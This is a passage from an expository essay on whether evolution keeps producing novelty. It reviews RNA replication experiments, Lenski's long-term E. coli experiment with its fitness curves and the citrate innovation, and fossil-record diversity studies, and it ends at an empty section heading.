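But selection for copying does not always shorten RNA. In *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) still supplied the enzyme but made one building block, CTP, scarce. After ten transfers at 2 per cent of the normal amount and another forty at 1 per cent, they had a variant that doubled every 1.16 minutes in the poor mixture, compared with 1.81 minutes for a variant from the normal mixture. The new variant had not adapted in either of the obvious ways, by becoming shorter or by containing less of the scarce building block. It also did better than the other variant when any of the other three building blocks was scarce.

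Levisohn and Spiegelman then selected RNA that resisted tubercidin triphosphate, a chemical that slows copying by taking the place of a normal building block. With the chemical present, the resistant variant doubled in 2.0 minutes and its predecessor in 4.1. Without the chemical, both took 1.0 minute. They concluded that the number of variants depended on "the ingenuity expended in designing the appropriate selective conditions". The rule stayed the same, but each new ability appeared only after the experimenters changed what an RNA needed to multiply.

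### RNA that encodes its own enzyme

Norikazu Ichihashi's group in Japan built a system in which the RNA has to carry the gene for the main part of the replicase. The starting molecule is about 2,040 building blocks long. The experimenters supply a translation system, a mixture of components from the bacterium *E. coli* that makes proteins from the instructions in RNA. The RNA therefore directs the production of replicase, which then copies RNA.

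Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, took this system through 240 rounds, including 120 that the group had already reported. The procedure was as follows:

1. Mix the RNA and the translation system into oil, to form about two billion water droplets. At the start there were about three RNA molecules per droplet.
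2. Keep the droplets at 37°C for five hours while the RNA multiplies.
3. Discard four-fifths of the droplets and replace them with fresh ones that contain the translation system but no RNA.
4. Stir hard, so that droplets fuse and divide and their contents mix. Then return to step 2.

A type of RNA that multiplies fivefold in each round keeps its numbers steady, and a slower one dwindles, without anyone measuring the RNAs and choosing which to keep. If the enzyme stopped copying a type, six billion molecules of it would fall to about one after fourteen rounds.

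Copying errors sometimes delete the middle of an RNA, including all or part of the replicase gene, but leave the ends that the enzyme recognizes. The result is a parasite, an RNA that makes no working replicase but is copied by replicase from other RNAs, its hosts. In Spiegelman's test tubes, an RNA could lose this gene and still be copied because the experimenters supplied the enzyme. In a droplet, an RNA without the gene can be copied only if a host in the same droplet makes the enzyme.

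The first parasites, about 220 building blocks long, appeared within two rounds. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues, 2020) covers the first 120 rounds. The researchers mixed equal amounts of common hosts and parasites from different rounds and measured how much each multiplied in three hours.

The original host less than doubled when copied with a parasite from round 13, which multiplied about 200-fold. A host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold with the same parasite, which hardly multiplied at all. By then, a new parasite had appeared that multiplied about 20-fold with the round-99 host. The new parasite less than doubled with a host from round 115, but another parasite had appeared that multiplied about 20-fold with the round-115 host and hardly at all with the round-99 host.

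The two later kinds of parasite were about 1,070 and 510 building blocks long. Both were longer than the first kind, although short RNAs take less time to copy. Furubayashi and colleagues suggest that the hosts' replicase had evolved to favor RNAs with a certain recognition site, which the shortest parasites lacked. A longer parasite that kept part of the site could then be copied when a shorter one could not. The parasites also contributed variation of their own. The shortest kind accumulated nine common mutations near one end of the RNA. The hosts accumulated none there, probably because such changes would interfere with making the replicase.

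### From one RNA to five

The original host lineage began to decline around round 72, and three new host lineages eventually replaced it. Until round 190, each new lineage's share of the host population swung between undetectable and almost 100 per cent. After that, each stayed above 3 per cent, and two parasite lineages persisted alongside them.

All five lineages used the same building blocks, so the fastest might have been expected to displace the rest. To see how they affected each other, Mizuuchi and colleagues took the most common RNA from each lineage at several rounds and tested which host's enzyme copied which RNA. They first put one host into the translation system without UTP, one of the four building blocks, so the host's enzyme accumulated but could not copy any RNA. Two hours later they diluted the mixture and added UTP, a second RNA and an antibiotic that stopped more enzyme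 from being made. If the second RNA then multiplied, the first host's enzyme must have copied it.

At round 120, the enzymes of hosts 1 and 2 each copied their own host's RNA but not the other host's. Host 2's enzyme also copied a parasite. A third host had appeared by about round 155 and relied mainly on host 2's enzyme. By round 228, host 2's enzyme copied all five RNAs, including host 1, which could also use its own enzyme. One parasite was a specialist that only host 2's enzyme copied. The other was a generalist that multiplied with any of the three enzymes, though less efficiently than the specialist did with host 2's.

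The group also ran two repeats, each starting with droplets from round 76 of the main run and continuing to round 240. In both, the RNA again diversified into several hosts and parasites that coexisted fairly stably, although the mutations were different. The later diversification was therefore probably not a fluke. But all three runs share their first 76 rounds, during which hosts evolved resistance to the earliest parasites, so the repeats can't show how often evolution from a single RNA would reach that stage.

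Mizuuchi and colleagues then started a fresh culture with equal amounts of the five RNAs from round 228. Host 3 soon disappeared, but the other four lasted for at least 22 rounds. Dilution alone would have reduced the original molecules by a factor of more than 100 trillion, so these four were multiplying. A simulation that used the measured copying rates gave the same result. Host 3 had lasted much longer in the main run, perhaps because another RNA that the researchers did not isolate had helped it. If so, the network had more than five members.

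The researchers also used the simulation to see what would happen if they removed one of the four lasting RNAs.

| RNA removed | What tended to die out | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | Generalist parasite | The specialist does better on host 2 and displaces the generalist. |
| Host 2 | Specialist parasite | No other host's enzyme copies it. |
| Specialist parasite | Host 1 | Host 2 multiplies slightly faster and resists the generalist better. |
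| General­ist parasite | Host 2, then the specialist parasite | The specialist harms only host 2, so host 1 displaces host 2 and the specialist loses its enzyme. |

In these simulations each parasite limits a different host, a form of frequency-dependent selection that keeps either host from taking over. Laboratory tests confirmed only that the specialist dies out without host 2. When the researchers left out any of the other three RNAs, the missing RNA soon reappeared, either from contamination or because mutation and recombination had produced it again. The evidence that the parasites keep both hosts in the network therefore comes mostly from the simulations.

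### The enzyme, the droplets and the parasites

At least three differences could explain why Spiegelman's RNA shrank while Ichihashi's diversified. Ichihashi's RNA encoded its own enzyme, multiplied in droplets, and had parasites.

Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016), in *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, found that host and parasite numbers rose and fell in the cycles typical of such pairs only when the RNAs were in droplets. In an undivided liquid, parasites can use all the replicase that hosts make, but droplets separate some hosts from parasites. If parasites scatter at random with an average of one per droplet, about 37 per cent of droplets have none, and hosts there can multiply undisturbed. At an average of three per droplet, only 5 per cent are free of parasites, so hosts become scarce, and then parasites do too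 because they lack replicase.

Hosts also benefit as the cooperators did when they often met their own clones. A host's enzyme copies only the RNAs in its droplet, which are more likely to include the host's own descendants than a random sample of the population.

Droplets help hosts survive but don't produce diversity by themselves. In an earlier experiment, Ichihashi's group used droplets in which hosts seldom met parasites to evolve RNA that encoded its own enzyme. Furubayashi and colleagues describe the hosts' evolution in that experiment as "unidirectional and rapidly slowing", and it favored shorter RNA, as Spiegelman's experiment had. The 240-round experiment began with a molecule from round 128 of the earlier one, and its descendants began to branch once they regularly met parasites. This is the best experimental evidence that parasites caused the branching, although it compares two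 separate experiments rather than parallel cultures that differed only in their parasites.

Simulations can isolate the parasites' effect more cleanly. Kamiura, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, modeled small networks in droplets. They tried many combinations of copying rates, ran each 100 times and counted how often every member survived for 100 rounds. Two hosts without a parasite seldom coexisted, and did so reliably only if each copied the other better than itself or if their rates matched in a way unlikely for real molecules. A host and a parasite coexisted across a much wider range of rates.

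A single host never sustained two parasites, because one displaced the other. A second host could often join a host and its parasite if it resisted the parasite and the vulnerable host had a compensating advantage in being copied. The most plausible route to a larger network was therefore a host, then a parasite, then a resistant host. Nobuto Takeuchi and Paulien Hogeweg had proposed this sequence based on earlier simulations, and Kamiura and colleagues present evidence that it occurred in the laboratory. Each arrival creates an opening for the next, as trees did for giraffes. Parasites also appeared in Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs.

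None of these studies isolates the effect of having RNA encode the enzyme. One way to do so would be to compare these droplets with ones in which the experimenters supplied finished replicase. There is good reason to think the encoding matters, because parasites of this kind could not exist without it. When the enzyme comes from outside, RNAs can still compete for it and for building blocks, but none depends on another to make it, so none can be a host.

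All three ingredients together do not guarantee diversity. In *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, Yukawa, Yoshiyama and colleagues (2026) evolved the same kind of RNA for 5,000 hours, more than four times as long as the 240-round experiment, but diluted it more often. Diversity fell and extinctions became frequent. The researchers attribute the loss of diversity mainly to the RNAs having less time to multiply between dilutions. The extinctions seem to have been caused by highly competitive parasites combined with the spread of hosts that multiplied poorly.

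Diluting less often might not be safer. *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles* (2026) models viruses and defective versions that can multiply only with help from intact ones. In this model, extinction is common when dilution is very slow, because the defective particles gain the advantage, and when it is very fast, because dilution removes both kinds. Coexistence is more common at intermediate rates. Whether parasites generate or destroy diversity thus depends partly on conditions that neither they nor their hosts control.

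Mizuuchi and colleagues observed novelty. One RNA whose enzyme copied its own kind gave rise to a host whose enzyme copied four other kinds, and to parasites that used the enzymes in different ways. Levisohn and Spiegelman had to change the mixture to get new abilities, but Mizuuchi and colleagues kept the procedure the same, and the RNAs changed the conditions for each other. The criterion was always being copied, but what an RNA needed to get copied changed whenever a new parasite or a resistant host became common.

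However, the diversification appeared to reach a limit rather than continue open-endedly. All five lineages were established by round 190, and they coexisted in a nearly stable state for the last fifty rounds. New variants kept replacing old ones in host 1, but some variants of host 2 remained common for the last hundred rounds. The last fifty rounds lasted only 250 hours, which is too short to rule out that more lineages would have appeared later.

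There may also have been little left for the RNAs to evolve. The host RNAs encode only one part of one enzyme, and their mutations can't alter the rest of the machinery, which the experimenters supply. Furubayashi and colleagues ask whether longer coevolution could make the hosts' RNA grow, which would at least give it room for a second gene.

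## Bacteria evolving in an unchanging flask

A bacterium can vary in far more ways than the RNAs in Ichihashi's droplets, because it has thousands of genes and builds all of its own copying machinery. In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put *E. coli* into twelve flasks to find out how long it would keep adapting if its surroundings stayed the same. The experiment is still running. Barrick (2025), who now leads it, reported in *Return of the coli* that it had reached 82,500 generations by late November 2025.

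*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes a daily routine that has hardly changed. A researcher moves 0.1 ml from each flask into 9.9 ml of fresh medium, which contains a little glucose, and keeps the new flask warm and shaking. The bacteria multiply until the glucose is gone. Because only one cell in a hundred is transferred, the population can grow 100-fold each day, which takes about 6.6 doublings. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen cells stay alive, so bacteria can later compete against their ancestors.

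As with the droplets, nobody picks the best cells. The set-up nearly meets the conditions under which theory predicts that mean fitness will rise. The bacteria reproduce asexually, and the low glucose keeps the cells sparse and their waste dilute, which weakens but does not eliminate frequency-dependent selection.

### Fitness measured by competition

Six of the populations descend from a strain that forms red colonies on a test plate, and six from an almost identical strain that forms white ones. The color makes no difference to fitness in the flask, but it lets researchers tell two competitors apart. They mix an evolved population with a reference strain of the other color, count the colonies from a sample, let the mixture grow for a day or more and count again. Relative fitness, w, is the ratio of the two growth rates:

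w = ln(final ÷ initial number of evolved cells) ÷ ln(final ÷ initial number of reference cells)

The counts are corrected for any dilution along the way. Suppose that in one day the ancestor multiplies 21-fold and the evolved bacteria 179-fold. Then w is 5.19/3.04, or about 1.70. That is roughly where a typical population stood after 50,000 generations, according to Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*

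More than half of that gain came in the first 5,000 generations, and progress then slowed. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski asked whether fitness was approaching a limit. They fitted two curves to the average fitness of the populations, with t as the number of generations:

- with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)
- without a ceiling: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

In the first curve, the fraction t/(t + 4431) approaches 1, so fitness can never exceed about 1.70. The second curve is a power law, which has no upper limit. Once t is large, every doubling of elapsed time multiplies fitness by about 1.07. The two curves are nearly identical early on and separate slowly.

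| Generation | Fitness on the curve with a ceiling | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 286,000 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The power law fitted better. It also accurately predicted later fitness from the first 20,000 generations alone, whereas the other curve underestimated it.

Two features of the bacteria can produce such a curve. Helpful mutations tend to add less fitness to cells that are already fit, so gains shrink. And because the bacteria don't exchange genes, helpful mutations in different cells compete instead of combining, and many are lost. In a model by Wiser and colleagues that included both features, fitness followed a power law.

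### The test on nine populations

The two curves predicted different gains for the next stretch of the experiment, and Lenski and colleagues tested these predictions with more than 1,100 competitions. They competed samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 against a bacterium from generation 40,000 instead of the original ancestor, because small differences are easier to measure between closely matched competitors. The curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3 per cent over those 20,000 generations, and the power law predicted 3.9 per cent. The actual gain averaged 5.1 per cent, and all nine populations in the test improved over both halves of the period.

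This is strong evidence against a ceiling at 1.70. It is weaker evidence that there is no ceiling at all, since a curve that levels off at 3, say, could look the same so far. The power law was also slightly off. It predicted a gain of 3.9 per cent, and the actual gain was 5.1 per cent, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The gains also showed no sign of slowing between the first half (2.4 per cent) and the second (2.7 per cent). Both discrepancies are in the opposite direction from what we would expect if fitness were about to level off.

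Individual populations also differed from the average. Three of the nine had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than before, and these were the three fittest. Another population was at least 4 per cent less fit than any of the others at every time point, and it improved the least even though it had the most room to catch up. Lenski and colleagues suggest that some of its early mutations, though helpful at the time, left it with fewer ways to improve.

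Growth without a limit can be very slow. To find when the power law reaches twice the ancestor's fitness, set w to 2 and solve for t:

t = (2^(1/0.0950) − 1) ÷ 0.00515 ≈ 286,000 generations

At 6.6 generations a day, that would take about 118 years of unbroken transfers. Fitness would reach three times the ancestor's after roughly 20 million generations, or 8,400 years, and ten times after about 2.7 billion years. The curve must eventually stop holding, because no cell can divide infinitely fast, but a search can make almost no visible progress even when it is very far from any limit.

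Improvement can speed up again when conditions change. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* reports an experiment in which nitrogen was the scarce resource. Bacteria that evolved in this medium for 1,000 generations became 56 per cent fitter than their immediate ancestors, while those that evolved for as long in Lenski's usual medium showed no significant gain. Levisohn and Spiegelman had also produced RNA with new abilities by changing what was scarce.

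### Fitter bacteria, the same growth

Evolved bacteria with a fitness of 1.7 have larger cells than their ancestor and outnumber it only when the two compete, so a flask of them alone doesn't end up with 70 per cent more cells. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, found a similar misreading of fitness on Wikipedia, which said that evolved populations grew about 70 per cent faster than the ancestor. The work cited for this claim reported that the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone.

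The daily routine also prevents populations from growing faster over the long run. Each day the population grows 100-fold and then loses 99 per cent of its cells, which returns it to its starting size. Each cell therefore leaves an average of one successor per day, as it did in 1988.

Kokko calls the general puzzle the stagnation paradox. If selection keeps improving fitness, and fitness means population growth, then populations should have been growing faster and faster since the Triassic, more than 200 million years ago. Sharks and ginkgoes already existed then, but no biologist believes they multiplied much more slowly than their living relatives do.

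The paradox disappears once rivals count as part of the environment. In a population of steady size, a type that leaves two successors per individual while it is rare leaves only one after replacing its rivals, just as type A lost its advantage after replacing type B. Here the loss equals the earlier gain, whereas among the cooperators it was three times the gain. Likewise, the bacteria in the flasks would easily outcompete their ancestors from 1988, but their current rivals are almost as good as they are.

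Improvement relative to rivals might also be an illusion, as it was in the cycle of toxin makers. Lenski describes a similar cycle in an experiment with yeast. Comparing every generation with a revived ancestor guards against this mistake. Arjan de Visser and Lenski also ran hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one of the twelve populations and found no significant sign of such a cycle. The bacteria have therefore become lastingly better at growing in this medium, even though their populations grow no more than before.

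### Fitness rankings that depend on the formula

The formula for w divides one growth rate by the other, but a researcher could just as reasonably subtract them. Fink and Manhart (2026) compare the two choices in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*. Dividing gives the advantage per reference-strain generation, while subtracting gives the advantage per daily cycle, which directly shows how much the ratio of the two types changes in a day.

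The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose population X multiplies 179-fold while the ancestor beside it multiplies 21-fold, and population Y multiplies 120-fold while the ancestor beside it multiplies 15-fold.

| | Per generation (w) | Per cycle (difference in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.70 | 2.14 |
| Y | 1.77 | 2.08 |

Y is fitter per generation because it gained its advantage over fewer doublings of the ancestor. X is fitter per cycle because its numbers rose 8.5-fold relative to the ancestor's, compared with 8-fold for Y. The ranking can reverse like this when some evolved bacteria use more glucose per new cell, so the glucose runs out after fewer doublings of the ancestor.

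Fink and Manhart recalculated the fitness of Lenski's twelve populations in both ways. The long-term trend was the same, but the ranking of the populations differed at almost every time point, and so did which population was fittest overall. The slow rise in average fitness is therefore better supported than any claim about which population is fittest.

The choice of fitness formula could have changed even the trend in fitness. In a model by Fink and Manhart, bacteria stop improving in how soon and how fast they grow, but continue to make fewer cells from the same food. Fitness per cycle then levels off, while fitness per generation (w) keeps rising because the ancestor completes fewer divisions in each competition. An experimenter who looked only at w would see continuing progress. The two measures don't disagree in this way in the real data.

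A short competition may also fail to predict which lineage will last. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grew more than 300 strains of yeast together for up to about 720 generations. Every strain that remained common had been among the fittest 5 per cent at the start, but identical cultures sometimes had different winners, probably in part because of new mutations.

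### A new food in one flask

None of these measures tracks novelty. A population could keep getting fitter forever by becoming slightly better at eating glucose, and much of the change in the flasks was of this kind. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) describes cells that became larger and started growing at once in fresh medium, whereas the ancestor took about an hour to start. The improvements were also repetitive. Lenski reports that in populations with normal mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered proteins fell in 2 per cent of the protein-coding genes. In Packard and colleagues' terms, these are performance innovations.

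The clearest niche innovation appeared after about 31,000 generations, in January 2003, when one flask turned unusually cloudy. Some of its bacteria had begun to eat citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take up when oxygen is present. The medium had always contained much more citrate than glucose, but only to help the cells obtain iron. Nobody had set citrate use as a target, and the bacteria that could eat it had a large supply of food to themselves.

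The bacteria already had the parts they needed to use citrate. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present. A rearrangement of DNA placed a copy of the gene beside a switch that is active when oxygen is present. The first citrate users still grew poorly on citrate, and further mutations improved their growth. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, calls this history a tale of "opportunity, contingency, and co-option".

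The ability to use citrate might have come from an extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations in that one population. To find out, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski replayed the population's evolution from samples frozen at different times. In 2008 they reported finding no citrate users among about 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among another 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often. The population had apparently acquired some enabling mutation by generation 20,000, long before anyone could see its effect. The team concluded that chance events in a population's history can have "a profound and lasting impact under the simplest conditions", a passage quoted in National Geographic's *History restricts and guides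 the evolution of innovations*.

Selection for growth may have delayed the innovation. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent*, argue that the population had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until competition subsided. In the early years, mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose were common, so a cell that could barely use citrate would probably have lost to relatives that carried them. Once such mutations became scarce, a weak citrate user had a better chance of surviving long enough to improve. Critics of objectives would expect selection for growth to eliminate a promising step that brought little immediate benefit. The later period is less favorable to their view, because the same selection then allowed that step to survive.

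Direct selection can produce citrate users much faster. Minnich and Hovde (2025) write in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no other citrate users have arisen in Lenski's flasks in the twenty years since the first. But in 2016, working with Dustin Van Hofwegen, they obtained dozens of citrate-using strains of *E. coli* within about 100 generations by growing the bacteria in conditions that specifically favored citrate use. The two results are compatible because earlier mutations mattered under Lenski's conditions but mattered much less when citrate was the main food. Having a target evidently helped, but only experimenters who already knew that citrate use was possible and interesting could have chosen that target.

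Citrate users soon dominated their flask and then diversified. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) reports that the older kind of bacteria, which could not use citrate, lived alongside them for more than 10,000 generations before dying out. The older kind was better at using glucose and also consumed substances that the citrate users released.

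The researchers left this flask out of the test on nine populations because a citrate user's success depends so much on how many bacteria of each kind are present that the usual competitions don't give a meaningful value of w. The best-known evidence that fitness keeps rising in the experiment therefore doesn't include the experiment's most striking novelty. The researchers also excluded two other populations because their cells no longer formed colonies that could be counted reliably.

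### Lineages that share a flask

One population split into two lineages that had coexisted for more than 40,000 generations by the time of Lenski's 2017 article. One lineage is better at using glucose, and the other is better at using acetate, a waste product that the bacteria release as they grow. Lenski and his colleagues had expected each helpful mutation to drive its competitors extinct, since a well-mixed flask with one main food seemed to have room for only one strain. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* points out that the two lineages kept evolving, yet no third strain arose that could replace them both.

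Such splits were common. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced DNA from whole populations every 500 generations. They found that lineages had coexisted for long periods in most of the twelve populations.

The DNA also suggests that these lineages had different niches. If two lineages simply compete, one should take over once it acquires a sufficiently helpful mutation. But *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* explains that some pairs coexisted for more than 10,000 generations while one mutation after another spread through all the members of a single lineage. Since none of these mutations enabled its lineage to displace the other, something was probably protecting whichever lineage became rare. Frequency-dependent selection does this if, for example, acetate users do better when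 few of them share the acetate. Researchers have shown directly that this kind of selection operates in one of the populations.

A shorter experiment could easily have missed all this. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports that a new coexisting lineage took about 16,000 generations on average to emerge in Lenski's flasks. It reports none in its own experiment, which ran for up to 3,000 generations with several species of microbe.

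A study on the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's publication list looked for stretches of DNA that the ancestor did not use but its descendants began to copy into RNA, a possible first step toward a new gene. Such stretches appeared frequently, but most of the mutations responsible occurred within the first 20,000 generations. Fitness has kept rising since then, so it is a poor guide to how often such stretches appear.

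The bacteria have evolved more ways of living than the experiment's designer expected, although the medium and the rule of selection stayed the same. But all the known ones depend on a few substances: the glucose and citrate that researchers supply, and the chemicals that the bacteria release. Acetate became a food only because growing bacteria made it, and the waste from citrate users created further opportunities. The number of additional niches the flasks can support probably depends on whether new kinds of bacteria keep releasing substances that others can evolve to eat.

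## The history of life under fixed physical laws

Ichihashi's RNA evolved for 1,200 hours, and Lenski's bacteria have evolved for less than forty years. Life has evolved for about four billion years under the same physical laws. Only a history that long can test the premise that evolution's novelty is unbounded. Fossils are the main evidence, and whether they support the premise depends heavily on what one counts.

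### Evolutionary activity in the fossil record

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, devised statistics that can be computed for both fossils and software. The first step is to choose which components to count. For fossils they chose taxonomic families, which are groups of related species such as cats, because family data are more complete than species data. Each family's activity counter rises by one for every unit of time the family exists, so its activity is its age. The idea is that innovations tend to last if they help the organisms that have them.

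Four statistics describe the system at any moment:

- Diversity is the number of families alive.
- Cumulative activity is the sum of their ages.
- Mean activity is cumulative activity divided by diversity.
- New activity is the sum of the ages that fall within a chosen low range, divided by diversity.

Suppose three families are 5, 40 and 105 million years old, and a family counts as new up to the age of 10 million years. Cumulative activity is 150, mean activity is 50, and new activity is 5/3, or about 1.7. Ten million years later all three survive, and a fourth family is 5 million years old. Cumulative activity has risen to 185, but mean activity has fallen to about 46 because the fourth family is so young.

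Bedau and colleagues use these statistics to sort evolving systems into three classes.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

Bedau and colleagues applied the test to a list of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and another of 3,358 families of marine animals. From the Cambrian on, the number of families rose despite several mass extinctions, new families kept appearing, and the average age of families did not keep growing. They therefore put the history of life in class 3, which a software world they also tested never reached. They suggested that bacteria in a laboratory vessel might belong in class 2, because space and time are limited there.

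Cumulative activity equals the number of families multiplied by their average age. If the average age is bounded, cumulative activity can grow without limit only if the number of families does. The conclusion about the history of life therefore depends on whether the number of families keeps rising.

No finite record could settle that under the paper's formal definition, by which a quantity is unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, stays above zero in the limit as time goes to infinity. The definition also excludes some quantities that have no ceiling. For example, a quantity that grows as the square root of time reaches 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the ratio falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps shrinking toward zero.

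The case for calling activity "adaptive" is also weaker for fossils than for software. For the software world, Bedau and colleagues built a "neutral shadow", a copy in which births and deaths happen at the same times but the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. Any activity beyond the shadow's is evidence of adaptation. They had no shadow for the fossils, and instead assumed that a badly adapted family would have died out before leaving fossils, though some families may have survived by luck. High diversity alone is not evidence of adaptation either, since the shadows often contained more genetic types than the software world because selection removes variants that would persist under chance alone.

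*Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2026) repeats the further objection that someone must choose the components in advance and that the statistics ignore changes in what a component does. Bedau and colleagues concede part of this. A new family of snails adds as much to the count as the first family of flying insects did.

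### Whether diversity levels off

The number of known families can rise for reasons unrelated to evolution. Paleontologists have more fossils to study from recent periods than from ancient ones, a bias known as the pull of the present. The places where fossils come from also differ between periods. Phillipi, Czekanski-Moir and Ivany (2024), in *Global Phanerozoic biodiversity*, measured the effect of these differences in location using a data set in which diversity never changes, records of 3,336 genera in today's shallow seas. (A genus is a group of closely related species, smaller than a family.) For each of 48 intervals since the Cambrian, they sampled the modern records in a pattern that matched the locations of that interval's fossils.

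Every rise and fall in the resulting curve came from sampling, yet the curve accounted for about half of the variation in raw fossil diversity and a quarter of the variation that remained after a standard correction for the number of fossils. Adding a single step up in diversity at the start of the Cenozoic, 66 million years ago, improved the fit and worked better than a steady rise over the whole record.

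Another way to reduce the bias is to compare regions of similar size. Roger Close and colleagues did so and found that marine diversity had not increased substantially for hundreds of millions of years (University of Birmingham, 2020). In *Global patterns are key to understanding macroevolution*, Guo and Kiessling (2026) warn that regional counts have their own problems, because a genus that first appears in a region may have migrated there, and one that disappears may survive elsewhere. Guo and Kiessling found that such movements and local losses account for up to 76 per cent of the apparent turnover in the regions they studied.

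If diversity has a ceiling, growth should slow as diversity approaches it. In the usual model, the logistic equation, the growth rate per genus is r(K − N)/K, where N is the number of genera, K is the maximum the environment can support and r is the growth rate when there are hardly any genera. The rate falls to 75 per cent of r when diversity is a quarter of the maximum, and to zero at the maximum. The paleontologist Steven Stanley (2006), not the Stanley who criticizes objectives, found that exponential growth, which has no ceiling, closely matched the marine curve.

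Cermeño, García-Comas and colleagues (2022), in *Post-extinction recovery of the Phanerozoic oceans and biodiversity hotspots*, suggest that a ceiling on diversity might exist but hardly matter, because repeated mass extinctions may have kept life far below it. They simulated marine animals diversifying around moving continents, with mass extinctions at the known dates. In the version they fitted to fossil data, most regions stayed below a quarter of their maximum diversity, and less than 2 per cent of the area of shallow sea exceeded half. When the researchers left out the Late Devonian extinction, later global diversity was two to three times as high.

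Balembois, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the drivers of marine biodiversity across the Phanerozoic*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their model calculates how many species the seas could support given the climate and the positions of the continents at each time. Its results correlate well with an index of fossil diversity (r = 0.73), although it leaves out mass extinctions. Balembois and colleagues infer that over millions of years diversity stays close to what the environment allows. But in the Cenozoic their curve flattens while the fossil index keeps rising. They suggest that the simulation may be flawed or that recent fossils may be better preserved. Another possible explanation is that organisms found new ways to live, which the model could not have represented because it draws on the same 100,000 virtual niches throughout.

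Studies suggest that high diversity slows further diversification in some groups but not others. Foote, Edie and Jablonski (2024), in *Ecological structure of diversity-dependent diversification in Phanerozoic marine bivalves*, found that clams and their relatives living on or partly above the seabed diversified more slowly when they were already diverse, while burrowing ones showed little such effect. In the tropical seas between Asia and Australia, tiny crustaceans called ostracods formed new species more slowly as their diversity grew, according to *Cenozoic history of the tropical marine biodiversity hotspot*.

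It is uncertain whether marine diversity is still rising, and knowing would not settle whether evolution is still producing novelty. The number of genera can stay steady while new kinds of organisms replace old ones. A rising number does not establish novelty either, since Cermeño and colleagues reproduced the increase of the last 150 million years without assuming any evolutionary innovation, by giving regions more time to accumulate genera.

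### New traits and repeated inventions

Counting traits comes closer to measuring novelty. A study by Geerat Vermeij of UC Davis and colleagues dated the origins of 96 traits in mollusks, the group that includes snails, clams and squid. According to the university, 46 of the traits arose in the first 96 million years and 50 in the next 444 million, so the rate fell from one every 2.1 million years to one every 8.9 million. Innovation sped up after mass extinctions but never returned to its early rate, and many of the later traits evolved more than once.

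This slowdown counts against the premise of unbounded novelty, but it may partly reflect hindsight. Biologists tend to consider a trait important if large groups share it, and a group needs time to become large. A trait that appeared five million years ago in one family of snails might look fundamental in another 300 million years, but few people would put it on such a list today.

Convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits, also suggests a limit, because a process with endless possibilities might be expected to repeat itself rarely. Biologists have counted many repeats:

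- Some plants use C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf before the plant turns it into sugar. It involves changes to hundreds or even thousands of genes, yet it has evolved more than 65 times, according to *Evolutionary Convergence of C4 Photosynthesis*.
- Lizards and snakes evolved teeth with several points from single-pointed teeth 24 times, as *Multiple evolutionary origins and losses of tooth complexity in squamates* reports. The change often accompanied a move toward eating plants.
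- Vermeij reviewed 55 innovations that had appeared repeatedly and 23 that were thought to be unique, such as the genetic code and feathers. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* notes that most of the unique ones are more than half a billion years old. Some of these may have had parallels that left no trace.

These repeats happened in organisms that already had much in common. All the plants that evolved C4 photosynthesis started with ordinary photosynthesis and many of the same enzymes. Their convergence is good evidence that few solutions are easy to reach from that starting point, but we can infer little from it about how many solutions exist in total. The repeats were also not exact, since different plants built the system from different enzymes and leaf structures. Even a trait that evolves for the sixty-fifth time can change the environment of other species. C4 plants came to dominate whole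 landscapes over the past 30 million years, which altered the food available to grazing animals there.

### Ceilings on size and speed

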